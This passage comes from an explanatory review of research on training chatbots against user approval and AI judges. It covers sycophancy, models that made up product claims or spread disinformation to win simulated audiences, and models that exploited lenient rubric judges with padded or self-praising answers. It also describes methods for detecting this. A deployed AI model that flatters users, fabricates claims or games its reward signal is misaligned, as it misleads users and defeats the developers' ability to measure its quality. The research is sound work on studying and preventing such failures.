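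That figure appears to be in percentage points, which makes the gap much larger than the wording suggests. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's chart shows the models' average as 48 above that baseline, or about 87%, more than twice the human rate. For a set of Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chart shows 51% for the models and 0% for the human baseline. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so this difference must also be in points.

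The comparison has limits. The researchers chose Reddit posts whose authors had been condemned by readers, so the human rate was zero by design. For general advice, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. They also tested only models available in 2025.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute, for example with relatives or housemates, and read an AI reply that took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

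Those 800 participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Few seem to have noticed the bias. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 7% of the people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who talked to the other chatbot.

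The experiments don't show whether people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because no group received balanced advice. According to the preprint's instructions for the live chats, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. People may simply dislike a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

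In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

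Making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic doesn't necessarily make it more popular, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, an ordinary one, and two sycophantic ones. When a simulated user kept challenging their answers to factual questions, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

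*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people can like a chatbot less when it is more sycophantic. The study's 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. In a version with stronger instructions, this gap was 59 points, and participants rated that version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

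The ordinary chatbot's advice moved people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although 82% of 249 experts had predicted that it would push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take useful information from the advice and discount the flattery they expect. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Most of the tasks were standard ones from economics, in which people have less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a friend.

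The four papers' findings are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to agreeable, then levels off or falls as it becomes flattering. Training on approval would then be unlikely to produce endless flattery but would still penalize a chatbot for telling people they are wrong.

### When the audience can't check

People can also approve of a false claim because they have no way to check it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over an audience in sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and the model then trained on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

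The simulated customers saw the two sales pitches but not the product description. In one example, the description of a watch case didn't mention its material. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention it either, but after training the model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", despite instructions to stay truthful. A customer who prefers silicone will pick that pitch, which rewards the model for making up the material.

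In the paper's most striking result, training raised the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, a 188.6% increase, while the audience's preference for its posts rose by 7.5 points. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%, although the audience's preference for its posts also rose slightly.

Two other headline comparisons are less reliable because they combine results from different training runs. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In their tables, the run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the 14.0% rise came from a run with a 5.9-point gain. For elections, the summary pairs the gain in votes from Llama with the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

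Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on these pairings. But GPT-4o mini's choices may differ from those of real customers or voters. El and Zou checked this only for sales, where people chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They did not test whether real people would reward false claims about candidates or news.

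### Predicting who will come back

Meta has since built a tool that predicts engagement with a chatbot before any user tries it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) explains that each live experiment takes seven days and that the company has more candidate versions than it can test. The tool helps staff decide which versions to test first.

The tool starts with a model trained on past conversations to predict whether a user will return for a new session within six hours. A candidate version of the chatbot answers 4,832 fixed prompts, and the model scores the answers. A formula then combines the change in score with three other features, including whether the candidate belongs to a more or less capable tier of models than the current version. The formula forecasts the change in engagement, with an interval around the forecast. If the interval includes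 zero, the tool does not predict whether engagement will rise or fall.

Li and colleagues compared these forecasts with live results for 489 pairs of chatbot versions from 27 experiments. The best evidence comes from the last 113 pairs, which Meta tested after the formula was final. The live experiments found 68 clear changes among these pairs. The tool predicted a clear rise or fall for 75 pairs and was right about 58. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real changes it correctly predicted, was 81.1%. Without the formula, the predictor's scores had an F1 of only 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, while the full tool never did.

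Most of that improvement came from information about the models' tiers. When the two versions belonged to different tiers, the formula raised F1 from 3.0% to 97.1%. Within the same tier, F1 rose from 63.0% to 66.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta uses the tool mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between sets of instructions, which usually means comparing versions from the same tier. The 81.1% therefore overstates how well the tool performs in its main use.

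Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare." A return within six hours, they note, doesn't show whether the assistant was useful, since people also come back when an answer didn't work. A chatbot that said goodbye too early might do well on this measure if users returned to finish the conversation. Li and colleagues want Meta to base its launch decisions on live experiments and human review. But the live experiments they describe also measure engagement, so any check on welfare would have to come from the human reviewers or a different measure.

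### What users know that annotators don't

Han and colleagues still make a good case for learning from users. The usual alternative is to pay expert annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' goals. Users often give hearts for companionship, recommendations and help with personal writing, where the right answer depends on who is asking. An annotator can't know whether a message to an estranged brother sounds like the person who will send it. The cancer patient who wanted a full account of his options is a better judge of whether 900 words was too long than a nurse who has never met him.

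Hearts come from separate conversations, while reward models usually learn from choices between two answers to the same question. To test how much this difference matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired choices and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled as preferred or not. A reward model trained on the single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs.

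User reactions also help developers find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can investigate a bad reply without rewarding the chatbot for avoiding thumbs-downs.

But users can judge an answer only on what they can see. The pregnant weightlifter gave a thumbs-up to an answer that left out the warning she most needed, and collecting more reactions from people in her position would not have revealed the omission. Users' reactions should therefore count for more on tone, length and whether the chatbot understood the request than on facts or safety.

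Han and colleagues propose a way to build this into training, though they have not tried it. The developer would count the reward for hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the two rewards together. A goodbye would then earn nothing unless the user was ready to leave. This would work only for faults that the helpfulness model can detect, and sycophancy may not be one of them. Naveed and Fain cite evidence that the kind of human preference data used to train such models can also favour answers that agree with the user over more truthful ones.

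## Training a system against a corrected judge

A developer who doesn't want to train on users' reactions can train on an AI judge's scores instead. The usual plan is to correct the judge until it agrees with experts, then treat it as safe to optimise against. This plan rests on three premises: the developer measured agreement on the kind of outputs that training will produce, the judge's remaining errors are random, and the rubric covers what matters. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt all three.

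### Over-optimisation

When a developer optimises a proxy for long enough, the proxy score often keeps rising after quality has levelled off or begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and recorded its scores from both the small model and the gold model.

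The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the small model's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.25, quality would peak when the developer picked the best of about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they went up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which bends down more slowly.

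Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, reached higher gold scores and lost less as optimisation continued. This is a good reason to correct a judge, because a better judge can be optimised against for longer before quality falls. It doesn't show that any level of agreement makes a judge safe. The gold model also defined quality in these experiments, so they leave out the mistakes people make when labelling answers.

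### Agreement measured before training

Developers usually measure agreement on answers from the untrained system, because those are the ones they have. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tracked how a judge's accuracy changed once training began. Wang trained two very small language models to solve school maths problems. The judge received each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. Wang calibrated its scores on solutions the models wrote before training.

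A judge with 3 billion parameters initially accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong solutions, and 86% after 100 training steps. On 200 new problems, the share of solutions it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 2%, and the judge accepted nearly every solution. This loss of specificity, seen here in a real training run, is what made the old correction wrong in the earlier pass-rate example.

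Better judges lost less reliability during training. One with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16% of the smaller model's wrong solutions to accepting 47%, while the model's accuracy stayed at 33%. But none of the 12 pairings of model and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the same training raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that model's improvement. The smaller model did not clearly improve with either kind of reward.

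The wrong solutions that passed were often nearly right. One had the right number of pictures for each of three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored it 0.82 out of 1.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, as in Gunjal and colleagues' formula. The general version also gives credit for avoiding listed faults, but these rubrics had no negative weights. In each subject, the researchers trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping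 everything else the same.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers separately and had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

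$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits two criteria with weights 3 and 1, and the panel rejects only the first, the rate is 75%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it.

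| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with medical experts (macro-F1) | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| HealthBench score at start, peak and end | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

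Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two judges' agreement with medical experts on answers from older GPT-4 models and found a difference of only four points. Given those figures, a developer might well choose the cheaper judge. The difference was far larger when models were trained against the judges. Two bigger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way, and the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points.

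The 65% rate is the false share of new credits only, not of the trained model's whole score. As a model runs out of real improvements, false credits will make up a larger share of the new ones. The panel's score for the weak-judge medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and ended at 0.36, so the model kept most of its real gain. On HealthBench it also finished well above its starting point. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. The weak judge's main fault was that its score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving.

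### Errors with a pattern

Random errors would do much less harm. If a judge's errors are independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given threshold. Keeping the high-scoring answers, or training that only makes them more common, therefore can't lower average quality. Several of Wang's models ended up much worse than they started, which independent errors can't explain.

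Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. For the pregnant weightlifter, a criterion might require the assistant to tell her to keep weights away from her abdomen and explain why, and the judge would pass an answer that gave no explanation. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related point, or just the right topic, instead of the specific point required. The weak judge made about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same.

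Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined which of a judge's errors affect a model's answers to questions outside the training data. In 814 training runs, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With an accurate judge, answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

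Models exploited a grader's random errors only on the training questions. One artificial grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers by an arbitrary rule. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones were rewarded. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance. A grader's information about individual answers also barely helped on new questions. In models trained with the answer key or by a much stronger judge, it added only about one correct answer per hundred.

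When a judge rejected most correct answers to one kind of question, the model did learn to stop answering that kind. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer at 96%. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. It could still answer most of the questions it refused, since it got 94% of those capitals right when the researchers blocked the words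 "I don't know".

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts a judge gave at a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused to answer 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

An agreement figure would barely show this problem. Eleven wrong verdicts out of 750 lower agreement by 1.5 percentage points, and a reviewer who checked 100 questions at random would find only one or two of the 12. The trained model's overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" also look normal, because a judge with a blind spot changes which questions the model refuses without increasing their number. But a few corrections can achieve a lot. In the experiment, accepting those 12 answers saved nearly the whole category. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question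 before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently.

The experiments tested only short factual answers. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in any category. So nobody yet knows whether blind spots spread in the same way through long answers, such as medical advice.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied its rubric perfectly would be limited by the rubric's flaws. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

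| Panel's rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the reversal. Criteria about what an answer should contain carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors and other faults carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way of being wrong, vague or long-winded. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the content criteria to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of false claims had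 almost no relation to how many content criteria an answer met.

The panel's verdict without the rubric is open to question. Under its instructions, the models had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they count against the kind of answer that training had produced. No person read the pairs, and patients might have preferred the longer answers. The loss was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the trained model was clearly better than the original by the criteria that HealthBench's physicians wrote.

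The developer can't fix the disagreement by correcting the judge, whoever is right about the answers. The same three models reversed their preference when the researchers removed the rubric, so the disagreement came from the rubric, not from how the judge applied it. Overall quality still fell less with a better judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

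### Staying close to the starting model

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model drifted, but the gold score for a given amount of drift was about the same as without the penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty throughout, and Yue and Vance used a larger one, but both teams still found the failures described above.

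The developer also has to decide how much drift to allow, and can't rely on the training judge's score to do so. In both of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. The developer needs a second measure, such as a panel, new human labels or, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose, a signal from the trained model's own probabilities.

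### Adding judges

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Yue and Vance tested four judges from four developers and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Two models trained against a majority vote of five judges still stopped giving 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had given correctly before training. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges shared three tendencies, so a panel of such judges would probably have them too.

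A grader that treats all kinds of question alike avoids the shared blind spot. Yue and Vance asked the untrained model each training question 32 times and used its majority answer as the key if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This worked about as well as the real answer key in five of six tests, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states. In the sixth test, the model was overconfident and needed a higher cut-off, and finding one requires some labelled answers. The method also requires questions with short answers that a program can match, so it can't grade medical advice.

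### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the trained model from relying on any one criterion. At each training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric when calculating the reward. They scored all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. An answer that opens with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" earns nothing for the summary whenever that criterion is left out.

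A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained without dropout, reached a score of 72% from the training judge, GPT-4o mini, on a hard set of HealthBench questions. Its score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Almost all of the training judge's errors were in the model's favor. At step 600, it credited 41.5% of the criteria when the stronger judge did not, and withheld credit on 2.5% when the stronger judge gave it.

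| Stronger judge's score, 8-billion-parameter model | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, peak | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to step 600, but a developer would have needed the stronger judge to know when to stop. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the late scores slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

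Rubrics often repeat a requirement in several criteria, so the same trick can still be rewarded after some of them are dropped. If three criteria share a requirement, dropping half the criteria at random removes all three about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested Block Dropout, which drops similar criteria as a group, so that the requirement disappears about half the time. It raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

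The medical gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. A repeat of the dropout run scored 23.1%. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage over dropout is measured against that weaker repeat, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower. The science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

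Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. If no line of the rubric mentions preeclampsia, no random selection of lines will reward the warning.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing rubric criteria before training starts. One AI model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but is bad in some other way. If the answer gets full marks and a separate AI judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs up to seven times.

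In one example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer says that the capital is Paris and that Paris is in Asia. This answer gets full marks under a rubric that checks only the name of the capital. The repaired rubric also checks the geography.

On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics repaired by RubricArmor reached 77.1%. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer, so the gain came from better criteria. The researchers then trained three small models on about 2,000 questions with each kind of rubric, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Its lead held when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which commonly inflate scores.

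This is only indirect evidence about over-optimisation, because the researchers compared finished models and didn't track quality against the rubric score during training. The method also depends on AI models to find the faults. If the attacking model misses a fault, or the quality judge fails to detect it, the rubric stays unchanged. If the judge flags something harmless, the repair can build that mistake into the reward. A clinician could replace the judge for the most important questions, but reviewing several attacks on each of thousands of rubrics would take the expert time that AI judges were meant to save.

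### Correcting the judge again during training

All these methods keep the judge or rubric fixed once training begins. A developer can instead pause training, collect human verdicts on the system's newest answers, retrain the judge and continue. This directly addresses the first premise, because people then correct the judge on the kind of output that training produces.

Gao and colleagues predicted how much this should help. If the developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

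$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on very small models. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 questions, a much larger gold model picked the better one, and a new reward model learned from those choices. In the first round, the gold model's score collapsed once the model being trained had drifted far enough from its starting point. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method the researchers tried left some over-optimisation after the fourth.

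Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest 1,000 labels also did far better than the first round, so fresh labels help even when the number of labels doesn't increase. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was only slightly better than using the latest one, although larger reward models benefited more.

In the best approach, Wolf and colleagues also discarded the trained model after each round and started again from the original. When they continued from the latest model instead, it never recovered from its early over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who discovers the problem late may therefore have to repeat the training as well as correct the judge.

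The gold model that supplied the labels in this experiment applied the same standard throughout and was not given another verdict before making its own. Human reviewers' standards shift over time, and their judgments are pulled toward verdicts they have already seen. By the later rounds, they would also be reading answers from a system trained to score well with a judge built on their own earlier verdicts.

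## Detecting the divergence

A developer who trains a system against a judge needs to know when over-optimisation begins and the score diverges from quality. The score alone can't show this. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum:

$$J = r + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is quality, $B$ is what an output gains from the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of $B$ while the average of $r$ stays flat or falls. If $J$ goes up by 10 points, $r$ may have risen by 10, or $B$ may have risen by 15 while $r$ fell by 5, and the score curve looks the same in both cases.

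The developer therefore needs information from outside the judge. The methods below differ in where they get this information and in what the developer must assume about quality to trust it.

### Human audits

The most direct method is to have people grade a random sample of recent outputs. They shouldn't see the judge's scores, which would anchor them, or know which version of the system wrote each output. This method assumes that the graders recognise quality when they read it.

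A few hundred grades are enough to expose a large gap. If people pass a share $p$ of $n$ answers, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of a health assistant's answers and physicians grade 200 of them. If the physicians pass 67%, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the 23-point gap is about seven standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If they pass 85%, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the gap is only two standard errors, which is borderline. Halving the standard error would take 800 answers.

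A gap at one moment doesn't prove divergence, because the judge may always have been too generous. The developer also needs an audit from before training. Comparing the two audits can make divergence obvious before anyone can be sure that quality has fallen. In the earlier example, tuning lowered the assistant's true pass rate from 77% to 67% while the judge's rose from 80% to 90%. With 200 grades at each point, the 10-point fall has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is weak evidence by itself. But the gap between the judge and the physicians grew by 20 points, from 3 to 23, which is more than four standard errors.

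Graders' standards may shift between the two audits, so the new batch should include some unmarked old answers.

The developer should also audit the highest-scoring outputs, because training makes outputs like these more common. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the worst kind made up 1% of outputs but got the highest score. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain two of these answers on average, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. Nearly all of the 50 highest-scoring outputs out of 5,000 would be of that kind. The developer has to keep grades from this second sample separate, because they can't be used to estimate the overall pass rate.

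*PReMISE* (2026) automates the check on high scores. Whenever a judge gives an output 7 or more out of 10, another AI model reads the output, the rubric and a good reference answer, and decides whether the score reflects quality or gaming of the rubric. This costs much less than having a physician check the output, but it relies on an AI model's judgment instead of the physician's.

### Reference judges

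A reference judge is a stronger or independent AI judge that grades the same outputs as the training judge but has no influence on training. It can grade thousands of outputs at every checkpoint. The developer has to assume that its grades reflect quality better than the training judge's and that it makes different mistakes.

In their dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues had both judges grade the model's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps. They tracked the reference score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the two score curves diverge, since it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount.

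That argument holds only if the bias affects every output equally. A reference judge biased against long answers will give lower scores as answers get longer, and in one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs the average answer nearly tripled in length. The reference score could then fall even if readers thought the answers were as good as before. Having people grade a few dozen answers from before and after the apparent turning point would help show whether the answers got worse.

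When the two judges share a bias, both scores rise together and the divergence stays hidden. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel of three models may share failures with the judges it checked. Each panel model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but against experts' labels each had a macro-F1 of only 0.79 to 0.81. The panel's unanimous verdicts did no better, at about 0.80. These figures show that a unanimous panel can be wrong, but they don't prove that the models share errors, because agreement and macro-F1 are different measures and experts also disagree with each other. The strong training judge also had a macro-F1 of 0.80, so some of the false credits that the panel found in that judge's verdicts may have been the panel's own mistakes.

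A reference judge that applies the training rubric will also miss anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found the reversal in their panel's preferences only because they also had the panel compare answers without the rubric.

### A judge with a known bias

Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows when a model began to exploit a real judge. Wang and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they do know. One AI judge scores each output against its rubric. A second looks for a single feature chosen by the researchers, and if it finds the feature, the output gets a bonus:

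$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Training uses only the biased score, and the researchers keep the clean score as their measure of quality. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions from HealthBench. For both kinds of task, each training run rewarded one of four features: particular words, friendly or blessing phrases, self-praise, or a rigid format.

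They date the start of the hacking, or onset, with two measures. One is the average gap between the biased and clean scores:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i) - J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

$N_t$ is the number of outputs at training step $t$. The bonus is always 0 or 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five earned it. The other measure is the percentage of high-scoring outputs that contain the shortcut:

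$$M(t) = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{outputs in } H_t \text{ with the shortcut}}{|H_t|}$$

$H_t$ is the set of outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99, and a text-matching rule identifies the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Since the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 pairs, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and percentages from 15% to 30%. They took the most common step as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

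Hacking took hold in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Log-reading agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health | Wording such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
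| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Neither measure shows whether the clean score has fallen, so the onset marks the spread of the shortcut rather than a loss of quality. In these six runs, however, the clean score leveled off or fell while the biased score kept rising.

The odds ratio helps explain why the onsets are so far apart. It compares the odds that a good answer contains the feature with the odds that a bad one does, using outputs from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. Within each task, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Wang and colleagues explain this by noting that training reinforces everything in a good answer, including an irrelevant phrase, so the phrase becomes more common and the model finds the bonus sooner. At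 first, self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the clean score discouraged it.

This pattern persisted when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, but it is based on six runs. The highest ratio is only 1.09, so the evidence mainly shows that shortcuts found in bad answers take longer to spread. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is at the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the feature was rare, and rarity may have delayed hacking in some of the other runs too.

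Once the model found a shortcut, its use of that shortcut usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the three-part format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time.

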